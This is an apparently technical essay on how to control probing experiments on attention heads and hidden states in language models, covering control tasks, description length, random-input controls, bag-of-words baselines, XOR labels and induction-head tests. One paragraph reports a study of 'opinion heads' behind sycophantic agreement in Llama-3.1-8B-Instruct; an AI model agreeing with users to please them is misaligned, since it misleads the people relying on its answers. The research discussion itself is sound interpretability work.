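Cover's result requires the points to be in general position, which here means that no 129 of them lie on one flat boundary. Points drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy this with probability one, according to *Aspects of a phase transition in high-dimensional random geometry* (2021). Real head outputs may not meet this condition. For instance, if a head's outputs vary in only 50 dimensions, the halfway point falls from 258 examples to 102.

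Training accuracy is therefore worthless on small datasets. The study of beliefs in videos trained its probes on 111 samples. If each head's output has 128 entries in general position, a probe can fit any labels at all on 111 samples, and an unpenalised probe would reach 100% training accuracy on a useless head as easily as on a useful one. (The researchers sensibly mapped validation accuracy instead.)

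Beyond the limit, a probe can no longer fit every random label, but it can still fit many. A linear probe that minimises squared error will get about 81% of 300 balanced random training labels right. With 4,734 labels, the size of the TruthfulQA training set, it will get about 57% right. The limit is much higher for the residual stream, which has 4,096 entries. Its halfway point is 8,194 examples, more than all 5,918 TruthfulQA pairs.

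The same count helps in designing control tasks. If the statements end in only 50 countries, a linear probe can fit any labels for them, so any head whose output identifies the country cleanly will score near the maximum. With 1,000 equally common last words, a linear probe on 128 entries would get only about 65%, even if the output identified every word perfectly. High selectivity may then mean only that the probe had too many words to memorise.

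### Does control accuracy measure the probe alone?

Control tasks were meant to isolate the probe's own learning, since no model can know random labels in advance. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by running the part-of-speech task and its control on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. Besides ordinary probes, they tried a method that uses GPT-2 itself to produce the tag. It adds a trained prefix of 200 vectors before the text and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The results, in percent:

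| Method | Model | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | trained | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 |
| Linear probe | random weights | 38.8 | 35.8 | 3.1 |
| MLP probe | trained | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 |
| MLP probe | random weights | 47.9 | 45.7 | 2.2 |
| Prompting | trained | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 |
| Prompting | random weights | 13.1 | 7.7 | 5.5 |

Control accuracy depends on how easily the vectors let a probe tell words apart, as well as on the probe itself. If only the probe mattered, control accuracy would be the same for both models, but it fell by 13 points for the linear probe and by 24 for the MLP. Prompting was the least selective method on the trained model, which should mean that it learns the most by itself, yet on the random model it barely beat the 12.6% majority baseline for the real tags.

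This is a good objection to treating control accuracy as a property of the probe alone, but it doesn't undermine the comparison of layers. Hewitt and Liang relied on the same dependence in that comparison, and they compare probes to craftspeople whose work depends on their materials as well as their skill. A control score from one head is a poor guide to the score from another, so a researcher who wants selectivity for a whole map has to run the control on every head.

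### The information-theoretic critique

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between a representation that encodes a task and a probe that learns it. They define probing as measuring how much information the vectors R contain about the label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains after making perfect use of the vector. A probe's average cross-entropy can't be lower than H(T | R), apart from sampling error, so H(T) minus the probe's cross-entropy is a lower bound on the information the vector carries about the label. A better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex it is.

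They also object to penalising memorisation, since knowing a language involves memorising many words. They point out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns each word's training label and guesses the most common label for new words. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore favours ones that memorise badly.

Hewitt and Liang's MLP often tagged singular names ending in -s, such as "Operations" in a company's name, as plural. They suspected that the MLP itself was combining separate clues about plurals and names, in which case its output would reflect ELMo less faithfully. Pimentel and colleagues argue the opposite, that a simple probe is more likely to mislead, because more complex probes make fewer mistakes overall.

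But they point out an awkward consequence of their definition. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, one could in principle reconstruct a sentence from its vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would then reveal facts about language and nothing about the model. The same argument applies to attention heads, because two different texts will almost always give a head at least slightly different outputs. A perfect probe would therefore do equally well on nearly every head, so an accuracy map is useful only because its probes are limited. Pimentel and colleagues accept that some vectors make information easier to extract than others, and recommend that future work define and measure this ease of extraction.

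A reply, *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), defends randomised controls within the same framework. It argues that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent ways of choosing a probe.

### Measuring description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that accounts for how hard it is to reach a given accuracy. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. This is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.15 bits at p = 0.9 and 3.3 bits at p = 0.1.

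Alice and Bob start without a trained probe, so Alice sends the first small block of labels uncompressed, using one bit per label if there are two classes. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the next, larger block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels. The total number of bits sent is the online codelength, which is shorter when the probe needs fewer examples to become accurate. Voita and Titov also tried a second code that includes the bits needed to send the probe's weights, and the two codes gave similar results.

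They repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with a large MLP. Layer 0 contains ELMo's word vectors before any context has been added.

| ELMo layer | Real tags, accuracy | Control tags, accuracy | Real tags, codelength | Control tags, codelength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbit | 302 kbit |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbit | 515 kbit |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbit | 717 kbit |

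At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. This can happen because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence but has only one random tag. The random tags still had a much longer codelength, the number of bits needed to send them, since the probe had to learn them word by word. Across ten probe designs, accuracy at layer 0 was higher on the random tags in eight cases, while codelength was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

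In a head map, codelength can distinguish two heads whose probes reach the same final accuracy when one probe needs far fewer training examples. Measuring it requires refitting each probe about ten times, which takes little compute for logistic regression on 128 entries. But a short code doesn't rule out shortcuts. If true answers are longer than false ones, a probe that detects length will also learn quickly and produce a short code.

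### A shuffle labelled as a control task

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, probed 12 models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families for characters' beliefs. They used the BigToM stories, as Zhu and colleagues had, but probed the residual stream instead of single heads. Probe accuracy on the character's belief reached about 80% in Llama-2-13B and about 60% in Pythia-12B.

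When they randomly permuted the labels, accuracy fell to chance. They call this a control task in Hewitt and Liang's sense, but it is a label shuffle, because permuting labels across examples leaves no pattern for a probe to memorise. The result doesn't support their conclusion that the belief representations are not a by-product of spurious correlations, since a shuffle removes spurious correlations along with real ones. It does support the narrower conclusion that the scores did not come from a fault such as testing on the training data.

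The paired versions of each story protect better against memorised words, because the statement alone doesn't reveal the label. Bortoletto and colleagues also compressed the vectors to between 2 and 1,000 principal components and found that a small number usually preserved most of the accuracy. Using fewer components limits how much a probe can memorise. By Cover's count, a probe on 100 components has an even chance of fitting 202 random labels, compared with 8,194 for a probe on a residual stream of 4,096 entries.

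### When a linear probe finds nothing

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, asked how early one can tell which answer a model will give to a multiple-choice question. They recorded the residual stream of DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, as it reasoned in writing about exam questions. They then trained probes to predict its final choice from the part of the reasoning written so far, and compared three of them on 528 new questions:

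| Probe | Accuracy at its best layer |
|---|---|
| Attention probe | 88.0% |
| Linear probe on one token | 31.9% |
| Attention probe trained on random labels | 28.2% |

Chance was about 28%. The attention probe reads the residual stream at every position so far, learns how much weight to give each one, and classifies the pooled result. It does not probe a particular attention head.

Boppana and colleagues take the random-label result as evidence that the attention probe reads out information already in the activations and does no extra computation. But a probe that computed the answers itself would also fall to chance on new questions if its training labels were random. The comparison rules out a fault in the procedure that would inflate scores on any set of labels, and does not show how much of the computation the probe does.

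The linear result shows that a low probe score doesn't necessarily mean the information is absent. With only that probe, the researchers might have concluded that the model's answer was not yet determined. The information was present, but the probe mostly missed it because it read one token at a time. A head map made at the last token can miss information for the same reason.

Information can also be present at the right token in a form that a linear probe can't use. Suppose a head's output has two entries, each +1 or −1, and a statement is true when they match. If all four combinations are equally common, logistic regression learns weights of zero and scores 50%, while a small MLP can score 100%.

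*Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* found signs of this in LLaMA-2-7B. It replaced the logistic probes on the heads with MLPs and averaged each head's output over several final tokens. The MLPs raised accuracy most in the first six layers, and information about truth appeared to be spread over many more heads than it had with linear probes. An MLP with one hidden layer worked best. Larger ones did worse, probably because they overfitted the roughly 800 training samples. The better probes also seem to have identified more useful heads. Steering with the full method scored 50.2% on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, compared with 43.0% without the improved probe.

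The MLPs' gain over linear probes in the early layers has two possible explanations. The early heads may already represent truth in a nonlinear form, or they may represent only the information needed to judge it, such as which city and country a statement mentions, and the MLP may have learned to compare them. A control task with random labels based on the words in each answer would help to choose between these explanations, but the study reports no random-label control. If the MLPs also beat the linear probes by a wide margin on this task in the first six layers, part of their advantage there could be memorisation.

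## What do random inputs and random tokens show?

Researchers can also leave the labels alone and randomise what the probe reads. These controls have no standard names. A "random baseline" can mean random numbers in place of head outputs, random words in the text or, in the work of Heidari and colleagues, a random direction for the probe itself. To interpret a result, one has to know what the researchers randomised and what they kept. Four versions are useful for attention heads:

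- A random-vector control replaces every head output with random numbers. The new vectors have as many entries as the head outputs and the same variance, and the model plays no part.
- A random-sequence control replaces the whole text with random tokens, runs the real model on them and keeps the original label.
- A partial-replacement control replaces some tokens, such as the names in a statement, and keeps the rest.
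- A random-position control leaves the text alone but reads the head at a randomly chosen token instead of the one where researchers expect the information.

| Control | What it breaks | Expected score if the probe reads task content | Faults it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | every link between the probe's inputs and the text | chance | scoring on training examples, choosing a head on the test set, a wrong figure for chance |
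| Random sequences | the link between the label and the words | chance | the same, plus labels that leak through length, padding or a fixed prompt |
| Partial replacement | the link between the label and the replaced words | near chance, if all the task content is gone | cue words or formats that predict the label |
| Random position | the link between the label and the place where the probe reads | lower than at the relevant token, but often above chance | a signal that the head carries all through the text |

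### Why every head scores at chance

Suppose the probe's inputs are random and independent of the labels. Its answer on a held-out example then carries no information about that example's label. Let q₁ be the share of examples to which the probe gives label 1 and p₁ the share that really have it, and so on for the other labels. Then

expected accuracy = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + …

With two equally common labels, the expected accuracy is 50% however the probe divides its answers. This is true whether the head encodes truth perfectly or encodes nothing, because the control replaces its output with noise. The same holds when the model reads wholly random text, provided that nothing about the text depends on the label. A score near chance on either control is therefore a check on the procedure and gives very little evidence about what the head encodes.

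The check is still worth running because it can catch a script that reports training accuracy by mistake. With a small training set, such a script would show 100% accuracy on pure noise. A map of 1,024 random "heads" would also show how much choosing the best one inflates its score.

A label shuffle detects the same faults as a random-vector control and is usually the better choice, because it keeps the real head outputs and the overlap between heads. Like a row-by-row shuffle, a random-vector control doesn't detect near-copies that appear in both the training and test sets, unless all copies of a text get the same random vector.

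### A control probe for *Pride and Prejudice*

Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*, used random vectors to support a claim about what BERT encodes. BERT is an early transformer that reads the words on both sides of each token. They used ChatGPT and a manual check to label 5,088 tokens from the first five chapters of *Pride and Prejudice* as time, space, causality, character or "others". They trained a linear probe on BERT's final-layer vectors, which have 768 entries and combine the outputs of all the heads. The test set had 1,527 tokens.

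The control used the same probe and labels but replaced BERT's vectors with random ones drawn from a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. The probe trained on BERT's vectors scored 94%, and the one trained on random vectors scored 47%.

The task has five classes, so the control probe's 47% is not the near-chance score it would be on a two-way task. Always answering "others" would score 70%. The control probe did worse than that because Bei and colleagues gave rare classes extra weight in training, which made it choose them too often. By the formula above, it must have answered "others" between about half and two thirds of the time. It is fairer to compare the real probe's 94% with the 70%, a gap of 24 points rather than 47. The real probe's balanced accuracy, which is its average recall over the five classes, was 0.83, compared with 0.20 for a probe with no information.

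These results support the claim that BERT's vectors contain information related to the labels. Bei and colleagues go further and conclude that BERT encodes "meaningful narrative information", which the control can't show. About 60% of the character tokens are pronouns and another 19% are proper nouns, so a probe that only recognised words like "he" and "Bennet" would do well. The 25 causality tokens are instances of only seven words, and 11 of the tokens are "for". Bei and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are tied to parts of speech, but they leave it to future work to compare the probe with a classifier given only parts of speech.

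They cite Hewitt and Liang as a model for their control, but it doesn't measure memorisation as Hewitt and Liang's control tasks do. A word such as "he" gets a new random vector every time it occurs, so the probe has nothing to memorise. If each word instead kept one random vector throughout the book, the control would show how well the probe could do from word identity alone.

### Random inputs that still carry information

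Some randomised inputs still carry information about the labels, so probes trained on them should not be expected to score at chance. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) multiplies each hidden state by a random matrix, reducing it to 64 numbers. Each number is a random mixture of the original entries, so much of the information can remain. The paper rightly treats this as a test of compression and uses shuffled labels to estimate chance.

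How much survives depends on the size of the original vector. In the earlier example of two round clouds of true and false answers, with centres two standard deviations apart, the best linear probe scores 84%. Mixing 128 entries down to 64 keeps about half of the squared distance between the centres, and accuracy falls only to about 76%. Mixing 4,096 entries down to 64 keeps one sixty-fourth of it, and accuracy falls to about 55%. The same control could therefore make a head look informative and a residual stream look almost uninformative, even though the original vectors separated the classes equally well.

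Another mistake is to use random inputs for one class only. If the "true" examples are real statements and the "false" ones are random tokens, the probe will learn to tell text from noise. *To See or To Please* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, shows how easily probes can detect noise. Probes distinguished a model's hidden states for noise images from those for real images with an accuracy of at least 0.99. When the researchers used only the states for real images and labelled them at random, probe accuracy did not exceed 0.53 at any layer of the three models tested.

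### Random text in the real model

A random-sequence control still runs the model, so any feature of the original input that the researchers keep can affect the head's output. Suppose true answers tend to be longer than false ones, and each random sequence has the length of the answer it replaces. If the head's output varies with position, a probe could then score above chance, which would expose length as a cue. If the researchers also randomise the lengths, they will miss this cue. Likewise, the control can expose a prompt that gives away the label by mistake only if the researchers keep that prompt.

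How researchers draw the random tokens also matters, because a uniform draw from the vocabulary includes tokens that the model hardly saw in training and may process oddly. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by shuffling the tokens of a randomly chosen real document, so that common tokens stay common. For a probing control, the document should be unrelated to the example, because shuffling the example's own tokens would keep all its words, and a probe could still use them.

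On random tokens, a probe should fall to chance only if its labels concern the content of the text. Random tokens still have positions, so a probe for a positional property should still beat chance. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, studied models in which some layers let each token attend only to a window of recent tokens. If a head spreads its attention evenly over a window of 64 tokens, its outputs at neighbouring positions are averages that share 63 of their 64 terms. At a distance of 32 they share half, and at a distance of 64 or more they share none. Vectors at nearby positions should therefore resemble each other more than distant ones do, regardless of what the tokens mean. Dawes and colleagues found this pattern on random tokens as well as on natural text, as their explanation predicts.

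### Replacing only some of the words

Partial replacement is more informative because it leaves the head something to encode. The method goes back to a sentence by the linguist Noam Chomsky, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but makes no sense. *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018) generated such sentences automatically to test whether language models could choose the right verb form without help from meaning. It replaced each content word with a random one that had the same part of speech and grammatical features, and kept words such as "the" and "of".

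Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, applied the idea to probes. They trained probes on vectors from BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a later variant of BERT) to recover which words in ordinary sentences depend on each other grammatically. They then tested the probes on sentences with many of the real words replaced by made-up but English-looking ones. For a probe that marks linked pairs of words, the share of correct links fell by an average of 15.4 points. BERT still beat a baseline that used no context by 20.4 points.

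A second probe estimates how far apart two words are in the grammatical tree. On this probe, BERT's lead over a baseline that ignores the words shrank from 0.078 to 0.037. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 obtained by linking every word to its neighbour. The probes had evidently used meaning as well as grammar.

Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, found smaller losses in five languages. They replaced words only with real words that had occurred elsewhere in the same grammatical role. On English, their probe found both the right link and its type for 67.9% of words in a multilingual BERT, and this fell by 4.1 points after the replacements. In mGPT, a multilingual model that processes text only from left to right, it fell by 6.5 points from 52.2%. The largest drop was 13.5 points, for Arabic in mGPT.

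The two studies used different probes and scores, so the drops aren't directly comparable. Part of the larger drop may come from the made-up words, which a tokenizer cuts into unusual pieces. Arps and colleagues also tried replacements that matched only the part of speech, and their probes did worse on these than on the better-fitting ones. A lower score can therefore reflect awkward replacements as well as the loss of meaning.

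Both studies kept the property that the probe was supposed to detect, so the remaining accuracy supported the original claim. A test of a truthfulness probe on a head usually does the opposite, replacing the facts but keeping the length, the format and any suspicious wording. If accuracy stayed high, the probe could be relying on the wording.

The interpretation also depends on whether researchers refit the probe. Applying the original probe to the altered text tests what that probe relied on, although it may fail because the text is unfamiliar. Training a new probe on the altered text shows what information the remaining words make decodable, whether or not the original probe used it. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell only applied the original probes, and they recommend also training probes on nonsense sentences before drawing conclusions about the models.

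### Heads that seem to track grammar

In the short ACL paper *Improving Syntactic Probing Correctness and Robustness with Control Tasks* (2023), Ma, Wang and colleagues designed two controls specifically for attention heads. They ranked the 144 heads in each of BERT-base and RoBERTa-base by how well each head connects words in five grammatical relations. These included subject and verb, verb and object, and a phrase and an earlier phrase that refers to the same thing.

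The four methods predict a word's partner without training probes. One uses a head's attention weights, and another combines those weights with the size of the value vectors. The other two hide one word of the pair and look for the word whose attention changes most. A prediction counts as correct if the true partner is among the top three.

The controls supply pairs that a head for grammar should not connect:

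- Random word substitution puts one word of a pair into the wrong form. "Members … introduced legislation" becomes "members … introduction legislation". Despite the name, the new word isn't random.
- Random label matching pairs a word with a randomly chosen, grammatically unrelated word from the same sentence and labels them as related.

Ma and colleagues lowered the rank of heads that scored well on these pairs, and then tested the five top-ranked heads on new sentences. The table gives the percentage of predictions that were correct, or that matched the false label in the last two rows, averaged over the four methods:

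| Test pairs | BERT, no controls | BERT, both controls | RoBERTa, no controls | RoBERTa, both controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | 52.3 | 53.5 | 57.0 | 58.9 |
| Related, but rarely found together | 48.7 | 57.9 | 55.2 | 59.2 |
| One word in the wrong form | 60.9 | 45.7 | 65.6 | 48.1 |
| Unrelated | 18.0 | 9.9 | 18.0 | 10.0 |

Many of the heads that ranked highly without controls connected words that often occur together, whether or not they were grammatically related. To test this, Ma and colleagues replaced one word of each related pair with another that had occurred with its partner fewer than five times in the English Wikipedia. With the plain attention method, accuracy in BERT fell from 54.0% on the original pairs to 41.4% on the rare ones. But with the methods that hide a word, accuracy was higher on the rare pairs in both models, so how often the words occur together can't be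 the whole explanation.

The improvement on rare pairs is the best evidence that the controls work, because the selection did not use such pairs. The lower scores on wrong-form and unrelated pairs are less surprising, since the controls removed heads for scoring well on such pairs. The rankings also became more stable, although stable rankings can still be wrong. Rank correlations between subsets of sentences that differed in length, number of clauses or distance between the two words rose from 0.22–0.38 to 0.75–0.96.

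The wrong-form pairs are hard to interpret. Without controls, the top heads connected them more often than correct pairs, and with both controls they still connected them almost half the time. "Introduction" stands where the verb should be and means nearly the same thing, so a head that tracks grammar could reasonably connect it to "members", and the result is not necessarily due to memorisation.

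The problem with frequent pairs probably extends to trained probes for truth. "Lima" and "Peru" often occur together, so a head that responds only to familiar pairs could look like one that encodes geographical facts. False statements with a familiar pair, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich", would help distinguish them.

### Reading the head somewhere else

A random-position control tests whether the information is specific to one token. In a left-to-right model, a head has no access to later words, so a probe must score at chance at positions before the key word, even on the best head. After the key word, many heads may carry the information. Averaging over random positions mixes these two cases, so it is better to report the score at each position separately.

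*Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses a version of this control on hidden states. It tests whether a model chooses a rhyme before writing the line by training probes at the line break to predict the rhyming word. As a control, it trains probes at ordinary positions in general text to predict the token several places ahead. At eight tokens ahead, the control probes did no better than a baseline based only on token frequency, in all layers of three models. Hidden states thus don't generally reveal words that far in advance. But the control changes the kind of text as well as the position, and poems may be more predictable, so other positions in the same poems would be a closer comparison. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) uses this closer design for a different question, comparing probes at the last token of a name with the same probes at other tokens in the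 dataset.

Position alone can also predict the label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict success from hidden states taken at different positions in a model's written reasoning. If success is more common at some positions than at others, a probe can score well just by detecting a state's position. The paper checks for this by shuffling the labels only among states from the same position, which preserves the success rate at each one. A probe that still beats chance after this shuffle must be using position.

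### One head under all four controls

Suppose a dataset has 2,000 statements such as "The city of Lima is in Peru.", half of them true. By accident, 70% of the true statements use "is" and 70% of the false ones use "lies", so a probe that detected only the verb would score 70%. We choose one head in advance, read it at the full stop, hold out 400 statements and fit a new probe for each control. All the scores are invented:

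| What the probe reads | Example | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real text | The city of Lima is in Peru. | 81% |
| Random vectors | – | 49% |
| Random sequences | blue seven onto chair grew tax wide him | 51% |
| Partial replacement: random names, same verb | The city of Oslo is in Chad. | 69% |
| Partial replacement: same names, random verb | The city of Lima lies in Peru. | 78% |
| Real text, average of the seven earlier tokens | The city of | 60% |

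The 49% and 51% are both within one standard error (2.5 points) of chance. They suggest that the code is sound, and they would have been the same for any other head. In practice, each figure should be an average over several draws, because a single draw can mislead. In a related control in *Inherited Heads* (2026), five random sets of 29 heads gave steering accuracies from 0.008 to 0.650.

The 69% score shows that the head's output contains information about the verb, and that a probe could use it. With the verb randomised, the names alone give 78%, 28 points above chance, so the 12-point gap between 69% and 81% doesn't measure what the facts contribute. The contributions of the verb and the names can't simply be added, because for most statements, true or false, both indicate the same answer. The flaw in the dataset adds about three points to the real score, a difference too small to measure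 precisely with 400 statements.

Refitting is important in this example because a random city is rarely in a random country, so nearly all the statements with random names are false. The original probe might label them all "false" and score 50%, even if it had also used the verb.

The 60% is an average over positions with very different scores. The probes score 50% at the first four tokens, which end with the city, 70% at the verb and "in", and 80% at the country. The information about truth appears as soon as the text contains it, so it is not specific to the full stop. The 78% doesn't prove that the head compares the city with the country, since it could reflect how familiar the pair is.

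### Repeated random tokens and heads that copy

Random tokens are also used in tests where a high score is the interesting result. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, showed models a random sequence of tokens followed by the same sequence again. Suppose "lamp" comes just before "seven" the first time. When "lamp" appears again, meaning and grammar don't help predict the next token, but a head can attend to the token that followed the first "lamp". Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that does this and whose output makes the model more likely to predict the token it attends to. Random tokens rule out the possibility that the head attends to "seven" only because it is a plausible next word, as might happen in ordinary text.

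The test needs no trained probe. For each token in the second copy, researchers measure the head's attention to the token that followed the same token in the first copy, then average these weights to get a prefix-matching score. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, used 16 sequences of 128 tokens, each repeated once, and counted heads scoring above 0.3 as induction heads. They give chance as 1/128, or 0.008, but found about 0.006 in an untrained model. The score is lower because a head that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens so far gives each one a weight between 1/129 and 1/256 during the second copy, for an average of 0.0054.

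Chance-level attention weights are much higher in short contexts. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) simulated random attention and found that a weight must reach 0.72 to be significant at the 1% level with a context of four tokens, but only 0.16 with 16 tokens.

Few heads in large models pass the test. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found that about 3% of heads in Llama-3-8B scored 0.3 or more, and some reached 0.98. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) ran the test on a model that handles both text and speech, and found that matching heads were distributed similarly for random text tokens, random speech tokens and a mixture of the two.

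The number of induction heads is a poor measure of how well a model copies. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a separate component for copying. These models had 4 induction heads in the test with 128 tokens, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, but reproduced random sequences more accurately.

There is good evidence that the test finds heads with a real function. Fittschen and colleagues used it to pick six heads in a model trained on English, then copied them and the model's first layer into an otherwise untrained model. After further training, the new model had 79% of the advantage a full copy would have given it, compared with 37% when they copied six random heads instead.

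Researchers also use repeated random tokens to check heads they found by other methods. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) identified heads in GPT-2 small by their role in completing sentences about two people. On repeated random tokens, the two heads it had labelled previous-token heads attended to the preceding token more than any other heads did, and two it had labelled induction heads were among the top five for induction.

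In other experiments, the random tokens are targets rather than inputs. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) disabled attention heads and measured the effect on the answer token to find the heads that write the model's answer. When it measured the effect on ten random tokens instead, no head stood out, and the largest average effect was about 0.06. The heads it found were therefore specific to the answer.

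The same kind of check could help with an accuracy map. If a head with an accurate probe also has a high prefix-matching score, it may just be copying a telling word from earlier in the text. A low score is weaker evidence against copying, because some heads copy meaningful words but not random tokens. Feucht and colleagues found heads that attend to the end of a multi-token word and seem to copy the whole word. These heads had little overlap with those that copy single tokens. Disabling the single-token heads in Llama-2-7B left the model unable to copy nonsense but still able to translate words. Disabling the whole-word heads harmed translation but not the copying of nonsense.

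*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identified ten "opinion heads" in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which become active when the user suggests an answer, and tested whether they were ordinary induction heads. Only 7 of the model's 1,024 heads passed its thresholds for both matching and copying random tokens, and the paper concludes that the opinion heads are a different group. But a user's suggested answer is usually a meaningful word or name, so a head that copies whole words could copy the answer and still score low on random tokens.

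## Could the input text alone produce the score?

Even with correct code, a probe can beat chance without showing anything the model learned. If the true statements in a dataset share certain words, a probe can succeed on any head that carries information about those words. Controls that use shuffled labels or random vectors cannot detect this, because they break the link between wording and label along with every other link. To measure how much of the score the wording explains, researchers have to keep the text and its labels but remove the model or use an untrained one.

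### Classifiers that never run the model

A bag-of-words classifier tests this without a language model. It represents a text by how often each word occurs and ignores the order, so "Lima is in Peru" and "Peru is in Lima" have the same representation. Researchers train a logistic classifier on these counts, with the same labels and the same split as the probes. If it scores 78% where the best head scores 81%, the words alone could account for most of what the probe achieves. But the head could still encode whether a statement is true, even in a dataset where the words also predict the label. Researchers can check by scoring the head's probe only on the held-out texts that the bag-of-words classifier gets wrong. If the head carries only information about word counts, its probe should mostly fail on those texts too.

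This baseline can be too weak. With 800 texts and several thousand different words, most words occur too rarely for the classifier to learn anything about them, and it can't use words missing from the training set. A probe on the token embeddings, the vectors the model looks up before its first layer, does better because related words have similar vectors. A head can gather information from many positions, so the fair comparison is usually a probe on the average embedding of the whole text, not on the last token's embedding.

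Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, used this baseline on Gemma 3 1B, a small model with 26 layers. The probe classified adjectives in fixed templates as positive or negative. It was trained on 144 prompts and tested on 48, with no adjective appearing in both sets. Using only the average token embedding, before any head had run, it classified every test prompt correctly. "Glorious" was new to the probe, but its embedding is close to that of "wonderful". Probes on the later layers also scored 96% to 100%, which would have looked impressive without the embedding result.

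Leung also subtracted the accuracy of a probe trained on shuffled labels from the real probe's accuracy, and the difference peaked at 0.73 at layer 3. The real probe scored about 1.00 there, so the shuffled probe must have scored about 0.27, far below chance. The prompts probably form two tight clusters, so a single unlucky shuffle can make the probe misclassify most of them.

### Labels that no single word gives away

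Wording is a much smaller problem when the label depends on two cues jointly and neither cue helps alone. Logicians call this relation exclusive or, or XOR. Leung built such a dataset by crossing the adjective with a negation:

| Adjective | Without "not" | With "not" |
|---|---|---|
| wonderful | positive | negative |
| terrible | negative | positive |

A linear classifier on word counts gives each word a fixed number and adds up the numbers. The two positive phrases, "wonderful" and "not terrible", together contain the same words as the two negative ones, "terrible" and "not wonderful". Both pairs therefore have the same total score, so the classifier can't put both positive phrases above zero and both negative ones below. It can get at most three of the four right. When all four are equally common, logistic regression scores about 50%, as in the earlier example of two entries that have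 to match, but another linear rule over the same words could reach 75%. A probe on an XOR label therefore has to score above 75% to show that anything has combined the cues.

With 192 training prompts and 64 held-out ones, Leung's probe on the embeddings scored exactly 50%. Accuracy was 59%, 64%, 56% and 73% at layers 1 to 4, then 88%, 97% and 98% at layers 5 to 7, and it reached 100% at layer 8. The firm evidence that the model combines the adjective and the negation starts at layer 5, because separate traces of the two could explain the earlier scores, which are all below 75%. Leung, however, interprets the whole rise as the range of layers over which the model builds the combined meaning.

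Models may also combine cues for no obvious reason. The forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* describes a test with statements such as "Alice: The city of Turin is not in Italy." Half the statements began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half contained "not". Probes on the residual stream of LLaMA-2-13B could tell almost perfectly whether a statement had exactly one of the features "Alice" and "not" (their XOR). The effect varies between models. One reader tested the XOR of the name and the sentiment of product reviews in another model and got at most 75%, despite more than 90% on each feature separately. Success on an XOR label therefore shows that the model combined two cues, but not that it represents the concept the researcher had in mind.

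### New topics and templates

If a probe relies on particular words, it should fail when those words change. In a transfer test, researchers train a probe on one topic or template, such as statements about cities, and apply it unchanged to another, such as statements about animals. Success rules out cues found only in the training data, but not cues that both datasets share, such as true answers being longer. Leung's embedding probe passed a test of this kind, transferring perfectly to new adjectives.

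A failed transfer is harder to interpret, because a feature that never varied in training can still spoil the probe's direction. Let a be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let b be +1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. Suppose the model's vectors contain a, b and their product ab as three separate entries of equal strength. (The product is the XOR of the two features in another notation.) In training data with only plain statements, ab equals a in every example, so the probe gives both entries the same weight:

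score = a + ab

The score is 2a for plain statements, so the probe is always correct on them. For negated statements it is a − a = 0, so the probe does no better than chance, even though the vectors contain an entry that encodes truth perfectly. If the product is half as strong, its weight in the probe also halves, and the score is 1.25a for plain statements and 0.75a for negated ones. The probe then classifies both correctly, but noise flips its answers more easily for negated statements.

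*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* reports results that are partly consistent with this. A truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, but one trained on plain statements transferred less well to negated ones. In practice, this means varying everything in the training data that the probe should ignore.

### Matching the two classes

Researchers can also remove a cue from a dataset by making it equally common in both classes. For statements about cities, this means using each city and country as often in true statements as in false ones. Other cues are properties of the model's response to the words, and researchers can balance these only after the model has responded, by discarding examples.

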